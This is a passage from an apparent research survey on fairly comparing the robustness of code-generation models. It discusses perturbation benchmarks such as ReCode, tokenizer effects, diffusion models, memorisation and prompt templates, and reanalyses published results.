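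The last difference is the training objective. CodeGen and GPT-J learned to predict each token from the ones before it. In most files, InCoder's training program moves one or more random stretches to the end and leaves markers in their place. The model still predicts tokens in order, but by the time it reaches a moved stretch, it has seen the code on both sides of the gap. This is called infilling. Diffusion models depart further from left-to-right prediction. They learn to restore tokens hidden at random throughout the text. To write a program, they start from a row of blanks and fill in several at each step.

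Training a model to infill seems to have little effect on ordinary scores, and results differ on whether it raises or lowers them. Fried and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same data. The infilling model scored 8% on HumanEval and 10.9% on MBPP, and the left-to-right model scored 6% and 8.9%. *CodeGen2* (2023) instead reports that infilling lowered HumanEval scores by about 1 point, and Rozière and colleagues also found small losses. A 2-point difference on HumanEval is only about three problems. All these scores are for unedited prompts, so they don't show whether infilling affects robustness.

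### Why CodeGen beats GPT-J and InCoder

CodeGen's architecture is partly copied from GPT-J. Both are Transformers, the standard design for language models. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Normally the feed-forward step works on the result of the attention step. GPT-J runs the two side by side, and Nijkamp and colleagues adopted this layout because it is faster on their hardware. If x is a layer's input, and leaving out some rescaling, the two layouts are:

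standard: h = x + attention(x), then output = h + feedforward(h)

parallel: output = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x)

CodeGen-NL and GPT-J were both trained on the Pile and have similar HumanEval scores. At the next smaller size, CodeGen-NL scores 6.7% and GPT-Neo, also trained on the Pile, scores 6.4%. Further training on code raised the 6B CodeGen model's score from 10.4% to 18.2% (Multi) and 26.1% (Mono) with no change in architecture, so most of CodeGen's lead over GPT-J on ordinary prompts comes from that training.

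CodeGen's lead in robustness may well have the same source, but ReCode's results can't confirm this because Wang and colleagues didn't test CodeGen-NL. Running ReCode on CodeGen-NL and GPT-J would be an easy check, since both models are public. If the two were equally fragile, architecture would be unlikely to explain CodeGen's lead.

InCoder is harder to compare with CodeGen because it differs in objective, tokenizer and data as well as in architecture. The networks are fairly similar, with a width of 4,096 in both and 32 layers in InCoder against 33 in CodeGen, but the training data differ far more. InCoder made one pass over its data, which included about 50 GB of Python. Based on the estimates of CodeGen's Python exposure and the length of its tokens, CodeGen-6B-multi processed about 150 GB of Python in its code training and CodeGen-6B-mono about 1,100 GB. The table lists these amounts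 with ReCode's results, averaged over its four categories of edit and two benchmarks.

| Model | Python processed | Nominal | Robust Pass | Robust Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Part of the Pile's 100 GB of code | 17.0% | 5.4% | 68.3% |
| InCoder-6B | 50 GB | 24.2% | 8.4% | 63.6% |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 150 GB, plus some in the Pile | 27.8% | 10.3% | 62.3% |
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 1,100 GB, plus some in the Pile | 41.9% | 17.4% | 56.6% |

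The models with more Python training do better on all three scores. Four models are too few to establish a rule, especially when two of them are related, but the pattern is what one would expect if Python training mattered more than network design.

How InCoder compares with CodeGen depends heavily on the CodeGen variant. On HumanEval prompts with edited docstrings, CodeGen-6B-mono solves 17 problems under every edit, CodeGen-6B-multi solves 12, and InCoder solves 11. A comparison with only the multi-language CodeGen would show the two families almost level on that test.

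Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute CodeGen's lead to more diverse training data, but the two models' data are much harder to compare by diversity than by amount. CodeGen was trained on the Pile and code in six languages, while InCoder was trained on code in 28 languages plus questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow.

Fried and colleagues' own experiments also give little support to the idea that more programming languages help on Python tests. They trained three left-to-right models with 1.3 billion parameters on different parts of InCoder's data:

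| Training data | Tokens | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 11 billion | 5% | 6.1% |
| Python and Stack Overflow | 25 billion | 9% | 9.8% |
| All languages and Stack Overflow | 52 billion | 6% | 8.9% |

Adding the other languages doubled the training tokens but slightly lowered both scores. This is another equal-exposure comparison, since each model went through the Python files once. The difference on HumanEval is only about five problems, though, and Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that adding languages helped slightly on Python at larger model sizes.

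Fried and colleagues credit the gain from Stack Overflow to its mixture of English and code. They may be right, but adding it also more than doubled the amount of training, which could have raised the scores by itself. InCoder's HumanEval score was still rising when its training ended, so the 6.7-billion-parameter model would probably have improved with more training.

### How to run a fairer comparison

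Three recent studies of general language models show how to compare architectures by training models for the comparison, and what remains difficult. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compares left-to-right prediction with diffusion. Allen-Zhu uses 64 training runs to test Canon layers, which mix each token's information with that of the three tokens before it. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary tokenizer-based model with one that takes in bytes and groups them into words.

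| Study | What the researchers matched | What still differed | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicentino | Data, training steps, batch size, width, number of layers | 31.6% more parameters in the diffusion model | Variety in generated children's stories |
| Allen-Zhu | Data and their order, width, number of layers, tokenizer | Position encoding, in the Transformers with Canon layers | Knowledge, common sense, finding facts in a text |
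| Neitemeier and colleagues | Data, compute per document | Up to 39% more parameters in the byte-and-word model | English questions, original and perturbed |

The main experiments in all three studies use ordinary text, not code, and only Neitemeier and colleagues tested perturbed prompts. The studies are useful here mainly as examples of method.

The diffusion model has 162.7 million parameters and the left-to-right model has 123.6 million, although Vicentino describes the generation method as the only variable. Some of the extra parameters encode how much of the text is hidden. Vicentino chose not to shrink the diffusion model to match, and says the gap complicates the results. Training a second left-to-right model with 162.7 million parameters could address this, because the diffusion model could then be compared with one model that has the same layers and another of the same size.

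Equal training steps can also be unfair. The left-to-right model reached its lowest validation loss at step 14,000 and then got worse, while the diffusion model was still improving when training stopped at step 20,000. A comparison at step 20,000 therefore sets a model past its best against one that hasn't reached its best. (The losses themselves aren't comparable, because the two models predict different things.)

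Vicentino found that 99.8% of the left-to-right model's stories began with the same word, "Once", while 93.4% of the diffusion model's had a unique five-word opening. Some of that difference may come from the text-generation settings. The diffusion model started at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, and had a penalty for repetition. Each model also had only one training run.

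Allen-Zhu's study is much larger, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion training tokens. It tuned the learning rate separately for every model, which was its most useful precaution. Its ordinary 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget, and Allen-Zhu attributes the difference to tuning. Adding Canon layers to the tuned model raised its average benchmark score by 0.8 points. If Allen-Zhu had tuned only the new design, readers could easily have mistaken the benefit of tuning for a benefit of Canon layers.

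The amount of training also matters. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gains from Canon layers were generally smaller than the variation between training runs. With at least ten times as many tokens and better data, the Transformer with Canon layers did better in all eight matched comparisons. An experiment that finds no difference between two architectures may be too small to detect one, and InCoder's training on 52 billion tokens would be small by this standard.

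Allen-Zhu also shows how easy it is to credit the wrong part of a design. Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention both replace attention with a memory of fixed size, but Gated DeltaNet updates it with a more elaborate rule. Gated DeltaNet scored up to 1.1 points higher on standard benchmarks. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to both, their scores came within 0.3 points of each other. The elaborate rule had apparently helped mostly by mixing neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do more simply.

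Both designs matched or beat the ordinary Transformer on standard benchmarks at nearly every size, but they couldn't reliably recall a birth year from a text with only 500 tokens of unrelated material. Models that score equally on ordinary prompts may therefore perform differently under other conditions, so robustness is worth testing directly.

Neitemeier and colleagues matched training compute, which illustrates why researchers can't match everything at once. A document of about 16,000 bytes is roughly 4,000 tokens for their ordinary model but only 2,700 words for the main part of the byte-and-word model. With fewer units to process, that model can have more parameters for the same cost:

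ordinary model: 4,000 tokens × 7.0 billion parameters ≈ 28 trillion

byte-and-word model: 2,700 words × 9.2 billion parameters ≈ 25 trillion

The small parts of the network that convert between bytes and words add a little to the second figure. If the researchers had matched parameters instead, the byte-and-word model would have had less compute. The better match depends on the purpose. Matching compute suits a developer with a fixed training budget, while matching parameters suits a user with limited memory. If good training data are scarce, it makes sense to match the data and train both models until they stop improving.

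A compute match also holds only for the kind of text used to calculate it. Neitemeier and colleagues matched their models on English and later trained both on German, which the tokenizer splits into many more pieces. The byte-and-word model then took only about half as much compute per document. Code has different spacing and word lengths from English, so anyone repeating the experiment on code would have to redo the matching.

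### Tokenizers and small edits

Tokenizers probably affect robustness because a common word is often a single token, and a misspelling usually splits it into several unfamiliar ones. The model then receives an entirely different sequence in place of the word, even if only one letter has changed.

The same can happen with names and spaces in code. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which one model's tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. With a space after the dot, the tokens are `.` and `factorial`. The program does the same thing either way, but adding the space changed the model's translation from wrong to right. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the variable name `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, but splits `sorted_lst` into two tokens.

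Li and colleagues tested nine models from three families on fixing, summarising and translating Java and Python code, using 24 rules to edit the code by changing names or adding spaces. They measured sensitivity, the share of edited examples on which the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Sensitivity averaged 9.3% for name changes and 8.3% for added spaces. It was higher when changing a name also changed how the tokenizer split it. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B, it was 10.8% when the split changed and 6.6% when it didn't, and the largest Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

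This fits the idea that tokenizers cause fragility, but Li and colleagues didn't swap any model's tokenizer, so other explanations are possible. Edited code is often rarer as well as split into different tokens. For instance, they found that a closing parenthesis followed directly by a dot is about 1,700 times as common on GitHub as the same pair with a space between. A model might do badly on the spaced form because it trained on few examples of it. The Llama models were the most sensitive family, but they are also general-purpose, while the other two families specialise in code.

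Fried and colleagues tested the effect of token boundaries more cleanly, though on a narrow task. InCoder had to choose between `max` and `min` to complete a piece of code. Its tokenizer normally treats `Math.max(` as one token. The researchers split such tokens without changing the text, so only the token boundaries differed. When InCoder scored the whole program from left to right, splitting lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points in all six languages tested, including a drop from 87.9% to 77.9% on Python. When it filled the gap instead, splitting lowered accuracy in three languages and raised it in the other three. Token boundaries can matter a lot, but the effect depends on how the model is used.

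InCoder's tokenizer unusually allows tokens to run across spaces, so a common phrase such as `import numpy as np` can be a single token. This cut the number of tokens in its training data by 45% compared with GPT-2's tokenizer. CodeGen uses GPT-2's vocabulary with added tokens for runs of spaces and tabs. ReCode gives only weak evidence that InCoder's longer tokens make it more fragile when the layout changes. Layout edits cause a Robust Drop of about 47% on HumanEval for InCoder and both 6B CodeGen models. On MBPP, the drop is 55% for InCoder, compared with 46% and 50% for the two CodeGen models.

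A comparison between families could at least report how each tokenizer handles the test programs. *TokEval* (2026) proposes several measures, including the share of programmer-chosen names that need more than one token and how often token boundaries line up with the units of the programming language. If one model's tokenizer splits far more of the names in a benchmark, that might explain a larger drop when the names change.

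The best evidence that the form of the input affects robustness comes from models that don't use an ordinary tokenizer. Neitemeier and colleagues compared a byte-and-word model with a tokenizer-based one on prompts in which they shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word, or put the whole prompt in capitals. The byte-and-word model lost less accuracy under every kind of edit and at every size. With capitals, the tokenizer-based model lost three times as much accuracy. Given "THE QUICK BROWN FOX", the byte-and-word model continued with "JUMPED OVER THE LAZY DOG", while the tokenizer-based model continued with "by John Updike".

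This result is more convincing because the researchers chose tasks on which the two models had similar scores before the edits, so a difference in ability is an unlikely explanation. The byte-and-word model has more parameters at the two larger sizes, but it was also more robust at the smallest size, where both models have about 1.1 billion. However, the researchers set the learning rates by a rule of thumb and didn't tune them for each model, which weakens the comparison.

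They also warn that splitting text at spaces may not suit code, where a string without spaces can contain several names and symbols. Still, Zheng and colleagues' byte-level model kept more of its score than their token-level model on ReCode's version of HumanEval. Two controlled comparisons, one on English and one on code, now favour smaller units of input. The evidence for tokenizers as a cause of fragility is stronger than the evidence for any feature of the network's layout, such as CodeGen's parallel layers.

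### Diffusion models for code

Diffusion models differ more from left-to-right code models than the other alternatives do. One argument that they should be more robust is that training hides a different set of tokens each time the model sees a program, so the model may come to rely less on exact wording. Fan, Heng and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Stable-DiffCoder* and point out that earlier comparisons often changed the data, architecture and training method at once.

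Stable-DiffCoder starts from a partly trained version of Seed-Coder, a left-to-right code model, and reuses its architecture and data. It was then trained on 1.3 trillion tokens with a form of diffusion that fills in blocks of four tokens. It did better than Seed-Coder overall on a broad set of code benchmarks, which is good evidence that the method works for code. To credit the gain to diffusion alone, one would also need to know that Seed-Coder had an equal amount of training from the same starting point.

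Fan and colleagues' smaller experiments, with 2.5 billion parameters, compare training methods at equal compute. Starting from a general left-to-right model, they trained it on new code in three ways. Left-to-right training on the code followed by a switch to diffusion gave the best final results, and full diffusion throughout gave the worst. They attribute this to hiding tokens at random, which often removes the evidence needed to restore them. For example, if the text is "a = 1, b = 2, a + b = 3; a = 3, b = 4, a + b = 7" and everything between "b = 2" and the final sum is hidden, the model learns to answer 7 when the visible values add up to 3.

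The ranking also depended on how many tokens the models wrote at a time. The model trained left-to-right before switching to diffusion did best at one or two tokens, but it did worse than the full diffusion model at 32. A comparison between the two kinds of model therefore has to report this setting and ideally try several values.

Answer length can also make a comparison unfair, because many diffusion models must be given the number of blanks to fill in advance. *DreamOn* (2026) reports that DreamCoder-7B, a diffusion model for code, filled gaps much less well with a fixed number of blanks than with the length of the correct answer. Supplying the correct length gives the diffusion model information that a left-to-right model doesn't get, while a badly chosen fixed length puts it at a disadvantage. *DreamOn*'s solution is to train the model to add and remove blanks during generation, which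 brought its scores close to those with the correct length.

There is less evidence on robustness. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) found that three diffusion models held up better than one left-to-right model of similar size on long inputs, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers note that the comparison was "not fully context-window matched", so the left-to-right model may have done worse because of its context length rather than how it generates text. Handling long inputs is also different from handling typos and renamed variables. Running ReCode on Stable-DiffCoder and Seed-Coder would measure the effect of those edits on two models that share an architecture and data.

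## Choosing languages, tasks and perturbations that favour no model

ReCode tests how models handle edited Python prompts. Wang and colleagues list the restriction to Python among its limitations and encourage others to extend the benchmark. The restriction matters little when two models have had similar amounts of Python training, but it favours one that has had far more than the other.

CodeGen-Mono, for example, processed about seven times as much Python during training as CodeGen-Multi. It solves more Python problems before any edits, which by itself raises its Robust Pass. Its training also covered more of the ways programmers name, indent and arrange Python code, so a reformatted Python prompt is less likely to be unusual for it. These advantages matter to someone writing Python, but they don't show that training on one language makes a model more robust in general.

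Testing the same pair in other languages would help to separate the explanations. Mono started from Multi's weights and then trained only on Python, so the two have had the same exposure to every other language, apart from snippets inside Python files. These are the estimates for the 2.7B models:

| Test language | Multi's exposure in code training | Mono's exposure in code training | What the test could show |
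|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 24 billion tokens | 174 billion tokens | The combined effect of more Python and longer training |
| Java | 45 billion | 45 billion | Whether extra Python training affects robustness in another trained language |
| PHP | Only snippets in other files | Only snippets in other files | Whether it affects robustness in a language outside the code-training data |

If Mono were more robust than Multi in Python but not in Java or PHP, its advantage would be specific to Python. The result is hard to predict because, on the original MBXP prompts, Mono did slightly worse than Multi in Java but better in PHP at 2 billion parameters and above. A study should also report each language separately, since an average depends on which languages the researchers chose.

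Liu and colleagues considered using the Java and JavaScript versions of MBPP but left them out because they were so similar to the original. That similarity would have been an advantage for comparing one-language and multi-language models.

### ReCode's edits in Java, C++ and JavaScript

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) adapts ReCode's edits to Java, C++ and JavaScript. It tests two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen-Multi, along with Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, two newer models with about 7 billion parameters. All six are multi-language models, and the study leaves out Python, so it can't show whether Python specialists are more robust.

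The problems come from HumanEval-X, which has about seven tests per problem in these languages. Rabbi and colleagues translated the tests of EvalPlus, a stricter version of HumanEval, which gave them more than 700 tests per problem. They dropped tests that make sense only in Python, such as those with lists that mix numbers and text. The new tests exposed faults in the reference solutions, and the researchers corrected 30 to 50 of these in each language. One CodeGen program for Fibonacci numbers passed the old tests but timed out on the 90th number.

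The same edit can be more severe in one language than in another. Changing tabs to spaces can break a Python program but doesn't affect how a Java program runs. Java function names usually look like `getPositive`, so the naming-style edit changes them to the form `get_positive`, the reverse of what it does in Python. Comparing models within one language is therefore safer than comparing languages.

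The table gives the average Robust Drop of the six models, calculated from the published results with the stricter tests. A model has to solve all five versions of a prompt under the strict rule, and at least three under the looser rule.

| Kind of edit | All five: Java | C++ | JavaScript | Three of five: Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 62% | 49% | 55% | 21% | 14% | 20% |
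| Function name | 54% | 40% | 37% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| Syntax | 38% | 57% | 40% | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Layout | 30% | 42% | 26% | 12% | 11% | 8% |

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in Java and least robust in C++, but their figures only partly support this. Java has the largest drops for docstring and function-name edits, while C++ has the largest for syntax edits and, under the strict rule, layout edits. Averaged over the four kinds of edit, the drops under the strict rule are 46% for Java, 47% for C++ and 39% for JavaScript.

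The C++ figures for syntax and layout also start from a doubtful baseline. Supplying half the solution raises CodeGen-2B-multi's score from 14% to 56% in Java and from 11% to 39% in JavaScript, but only from 12% to 13% in C++. Half a correct solution should help in any language, so the C++ prompts or grading may be faulty.

Randomness probably inflates the strict drops. Rabbi and colleagues describe their method as greedy, but they report a sampling temperature of 0.2 and say that identical prompts can produce different programs. Changing a docstring to the past tense produces the same prompt all five times, yet CodeGen-2B-multi loses 39% to 45% of its successes under this edit. In ReCode, where decoding was greedy, the same edit slightly raised CodeGen-2B-mono's score.

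Their category scores aren't comparable with ReCode's either, because ReCode requires a model to succeed under every edit in a category, while these figures are averages over the edits. Dead code again causes the largest drops among the syntax edits, removing 75% to 96% of successes for every model in every language. In Java, Magicoder falls from 86% to 4% with dead code inserted, but stays at 64% or above under each of the other five syntax edits.

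The results support the researchers' conclusion that larger models are not reliably more robust. Three languages and four kinds of edit give 12 comparisons for each model family. CodeGen-6B-multi has a larger strict drop than the 2B version in seven of them, including all four in Java, where its Robust Pass is also always lower. InCoder-6B does better than InCoder-1B in eight and worse in three. However, results from two pairs of small models can't establish whether the conclusion holds for much larger ones.

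The two newer models show how much the test language can matter. These are their results for docstring edits, in percent:

| Language | Nominal: Magicoder | Qwen | Robust Pass: Magicoder | Qwen | Robust Drop: Magicoder | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 63 | 55 | 42 | 27 | 33 | 52 |
| C++ | 55 | 57 | 37 | 38 | 32 | 34 |
| JavaScript | 51 | 60 | 30 | 35 | 41 | 42 |

Magicoder would appear far more robust in a study of Java alone, but in a study of JavaScript alone the two models would appear about equally fragile, with Qwen solving more problems. The scores call for caution because, on the unedited prompts, both models score exactly 2 points higher with the old tests than with the new ones in every language, whether or not they are given half the solution. Real results would rarely be so uniform.

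A weak result in one language can also come from the way a test runs the code. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, reports that Qwen3 scored 88.0% when translating Java into Python but 55.8% when translating Python into Java, where its robustness drop was 38.3%. Qwen3 did worse in Java because its methods often broke the test framework's format rules. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem. Anyone testing in a new language should therefore read some of the failed programs before blaming the model's grasp of the language.

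### Checking that an edit keeps the meaning

A simple way to check an edit to code is to apply it to the reference solution and run the tests. If a solution with a renamed variable still passes, the edit probably kept the program's behaviour.

Edits to English are harder to check. Wang and colleagues used a language model to score the similarity of original and edited text, but they consider human judgement more reliable. Their method gave `interperse` and `intErpErse` a similarity of 0.21 out of 1, although the two differ only in capitals. A score could also be too high, since changing "largest" to "smallest" reverses a task but leaves nearly all its words the same.

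In ReCode, five experienced Python programmers scored each sampled prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average for preservation of meaning was 0.92 on both HumanEval and MBPP. Edited prompts scored lower than the originals for naturalness, mainly because of typos. They averaged 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP, against 0.92 for the originals on both.

The raters agreed moderately well about meaning, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 for HumanEval and 0.46 for MBPP (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Rabbi and colleagues had two raters score each of 300 pairs for similarity of meaning. The average score was about 0.95, but agreement between the raters, on a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.06 to 0.26. Agreement this weak is poor evidence that the raters could pick out the damaged prompts, although such measures can be low simply because nearly every pair gets the same high rating.

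Under worst-case scoring, a small share of damaged prompts can greatly affect the results. In ReCode's sample, most raters found the meaning fully preserved in 90% of pairs. ReCode has 38 docstring prompts per problem. If each had an independent 10% chance of damage, the chance that all 38 were intact would be 0.9³⁸, or about 2%. The real chance is probably much higher because damage tends to cluster in certain edits. A model can also often recover a damaged prompt's meaning from the worked examples. But a few bad edits could still account for many of the failures.

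Synonym edits are the most likely to garble a task. Wang and colleagues illustrate theirs with a task about words of at least four characters in a string. After the edit, the description refers to words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

Liu and colleagues checked 381 of their 38,692 edited prompts by hand, sampling in proportion to the size of each benchmark and toolkit. ReCode's edits generally kept the meaning, but OpenAttack's synonym and character edits sometimes damaged it. The DeepWordBug method replaced the letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same but is a different Unicode character. This substitution may be a fair test of resistance to deliberate attacks, but few people would make it by accident.

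The study gives no error rate, and only about 80 of the checked prompts came from OpenAttack, or roughly 14 for each of its six methods. That is too few to show which methods are safe to use. This uncertainty matters for the comparison of training languages because OpenAttack's methods also produced the study's largest gap between CodeGen-Mono and CodeGen-Multi.

### Edits that programmers recognise

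For *NLPerturbator*, Chen and colleagues collected 43 papers on robustness, drew up 25 kinds of edit, and asked programmers in industry and research which were realistic. Of the 57 who replied, 52 had used language models to write code. The researchers kept the 18 kinds that a majority thought could occur in practice.

The seven perturbations they rejected include random character swaps, which earlier robustness studies had used, and inserting a synonym beside the original word ("find discover"), which is one of ReCode's ten docstring edits. Respondents also suggested how errors happen, for example that short words such as "to" are more likely to be doubled.

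An edit that people consider realistic can still produce unnatural prompts when a program applies it. In the survey, 96.2% of respondents called replacing a word with a synonym realistic, the highest share for any edit. But when Chen and colleagues automated this edit with a standard synonym dictionary, only 21.3% of the HumanEval prompts and 41.2% of the MBPP prompts looked natural. In one prompt about odd numbers, "odd" became "queer". Two of the researchers read every edited prompt and rewrote the bad ones by hand.

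They then tested six models from 2022 and 2023. The table gives pass@1 in percent. The edited score is an average over all 18 kinds of edit and three combinations of them.

| Model | HumanEval: original | Edited | MBPP: original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-6B | 16.1 | 15.2 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | 30.5 | 29.4 | 49.6 | 48.5 |
| CodeGeeX2 | 33.2 | 31.9 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B-mono | 33.4 | 32.2 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
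| StarCoder | 33.9 | 33.3 | 56.0 | 55.2 |
| WizardCoder-Python-7B | 43.9 | 43.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

Every model lost between 0.5 and 1.3 points. The average drops of 4.8% and 6.1% in the paper's abstract come from a single edit, which turns an instruction into a question ("Can you write...?"). Across all edits, the average drop is 2.8% on HumanEval and 1.9% on MBPP.

These falls are far smaller than ReCode's, partly because a model doesn't have to stay correct under every edit, and perhaps because people had repaired the prompts. Individual failures could still be striking. For example, when the word "it" appeared twice in a task about counting distinct characters regardless of case, StarCoder left out the step that ignores case.

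Whether an edit keeps the meaning also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues added misleading comments to programs and asked models to predict the output. The right answer stays the same because the code alone determines the output. These comments caused the largest average drop of any edit they tested, 20.0%. In a prompt that asks a model to write code, a misleading comment could change the request.

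*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) rewrites coding problems as stories or games, changes numbers and adds negations. It describes all of these edits as semantically aligned. But changing a number or adding a "not" can easily create a different problem, so each edit of this kind needs checking.

### Edits that should change the answer

A model can pass every test described so far by ignoring most of its prompt. Suppose a function is named `find_max` and its docstring asks for the largest number in a list. A model that uses only the name will write the right program however many typos the docstring contains, so its Robust Drop for docstring edits will be zero.

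Changing the docstring and its examples to ask for the smallest number would expose a model that relies on the function name, because it would write the same program as before when it should write a different one.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by making edits of this kind to 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They deleted words, replaced common words with obscure technical terms, or swapped a key word such as "max" for "min". They edited each problem up to ten times in succession and ran every generated program on the original tests. They also repeated the experiment after replacing the function's name with a neutral placeholder.

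| Edit | Programs passing the original tests: name kept | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
| Obscure terms | 56% | 46% |
| Key word swapped | 46% | 34% |

With the name in place, deleting words had almost no effect on the failure rate, which was about 8% to 15% before any edits. Ismailov and Asanova report that this held even with 90% of the prompt gone, but their description of the method makes that figure unclear, because deleting 10% of the remaining words ten times would leave about a third of them. Either way, the models were getting much of what they needed from something other than the deleted words, and the drop in performance when the name was hidden suggests that the name supplied a lot of it.

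The results for swapped words are more worrying, because 46% of programs still passed the original tests after a change that should have altered the task. On a test that used only harmless edits, this behaviour would look like robustness.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A program that fails the old tests may be wrong or may correctly solve the new task, and the researchers didn't write new tests to tell which. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six models tested, also chose the replacement words, and some of its changes arguably didn't alter the task. One problem defined a segment of text as a run of "non-space characters", which Claude changed to "non-space phonemes". Every model still split the text at spaces, and many programmers would probably have done the same.

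A better test would include new unit tests for each changed task, checked against a new reference solution. Each problem would have an original prompt, several harmless edits and at least one edit that changes the answer. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of memorisation in code models, lists some suitable changes, such as a different constant or loop boundary. A model should count as robust only if it stays correct under the harmless edits and adapts its answer to the others.

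### When memorisation looks like fragility

Memorised solutions can make a model look either more fragile or more capable than it is. Suppose two models can each work out 60 of 100 problems regardless of wording, and one has also memorised solutions to another 20.

| Model | Nominal score | Robust Pass | Robust Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memorised solutions | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 20 memorised, edits disrupt recall | 80% | 60% | 25% |
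| 20 memorised, recall survives the edits | 80% | 80% | 0% |

The model in the second row looks fragile, although it is just as good at new problems as the model in the first. The model in the third row looks better than it is. The outcome depends on whether the edits change the words that trigger recall. If the trigger is the function's name, editing the docstring will leave the inflated score in place, and renaming the function will lower it. Ismailov and Asanova's results are consistent with names acting as triggers, although a descriptive name also helps a model that has memorised nothing.

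Memorisation varies between models because their training data differ in content and date. CodeGen's Python data could include HumanEval and MBPP problems, while StarCoder's developers removed files that matched them. In Rabbi and colleagues' study, CodeGen and InCoder are older than HumanEval-X, but Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder are newer and could have been trained on it. The newer models are stronger, but part of their lead might come from training on its problems.

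The usual remedy is to use problems published after the models' training data ends. When two models have different cut-off dates, the later date should apply to both. If one model's data ends in March 2025 and the other's in September 2025, a fair test would use problems from October 2025 onwards. The cut-off dates should also account for any later tuning, which can add newer data.

Problems from before a model's training cut-off remain useful for comparison with later ones of similar difficulty. If the model's Robust Drop is large only on the older problems, the perturbations probably disrupted its recall of memorised solutions. If the drop is equally large on both, the model is probably fragile.

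### Tests for current models

HumanEval and MBPP now do little to separate the strongest models. The best models fail only about four of HumanEval's 164 problems, so a difference of one or two problems between them means very little.

Edited versions can still reveal differences between models. For example, renaming variables revealed a difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in Spiess and colleagues' output-prediction test. With HumanEval, though, it would be hard to tell whether fragility or memorisation caused such a gap.

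Both benchmarks can still show differences among older and smaller models. Even Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 51% to 63% of the problems under Rabbi and colleagues' stricter tests.

For newer models, collections of dated programming-contest problems are a better starting point. The LeetCode collection that Ismailov and Asanova used has 2,869 problems with tests, and LiveCodeBench records the release date of each problem. The problems must also be hard, because the models in Ismailov and Asanova's study already solved roughly 85% to 92% of their sample in mid-2025.

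Another possible task is predicting a program's output, but some of the easier edits may no longer separate the best models. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the average drop was 3% or less for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Many programmers now use coding agents, software that lets a model read files, run programs and revise its work over many steps. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tests agents on code rewritten without changing its behaviour. It finds that agents are sensitive to the structure of the surrounding code, and that robustness rankings can change when the same model runs inside a different agent. A comparison of models therefore has to run them all in the same agent software, and preferably repeat the test with a second agent.

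## Running base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on equal terms

Code models come in three main kinds, and each suits a different kind of prompt. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it continues whatever text it gets. HumanEval suits base models because each prompt is the top of a Python file and the model only has to write the rest. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and good replies. Its input should follow a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, sometimes at great length.

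Anyone who compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models has to decide how to present each problem, when to stop the output and which part of it to run. Any of these decisions can make one model look better or more robust than another for reasons unrelated to training.

### How run-time settings create false differences

The prompt template can change what kind of document a model continues. A function with a docstring and no body could come from a finished program or a homework sheet. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, ran 24 open models on HumanEval's plain prompts and found that many of them often begin the function with a placeholder such as `# Your code here`. Seed-Coder-8B never did this, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B did it on 35% of problems, and GrammarCoder-1.5B on 80%.

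Placeholder comments can distort a comparison of model sizes. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 82 of the 164 problems from the plain prompts, and the 1.5B version solved 70. When the researchers blocked placeholder comments, the models solved 83 and 82, so the larger model's lead shrank from 12 problems to one. Blocking these comments made little difference for most other models.

A single comment at the top of the file can also change how a model begins a function. The median model started 62% of functions with a placeholder or an empty stub when the comment suggested an exercise, but 18% when it suggested finished reference code. The rate was lower with the reference-code comment for all 23 models with comparable results. Even rewriting a docstring's worked examples as ordinary prose made 15 of the 23 more likely to put off writing the code. That edit keeps the task's meaning, so a robustness test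 would record the resulting failures as fragility, even if the model could solve the task and had only misidentified the kind of file.

The problem disappeared when Zhang and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the tasks through a chat template and let them answer freely. So if a study tests a base model on plain prompts and its instruction-tuned version through a chat template, some of the apparent benefit of instruction tuning may come from the template.

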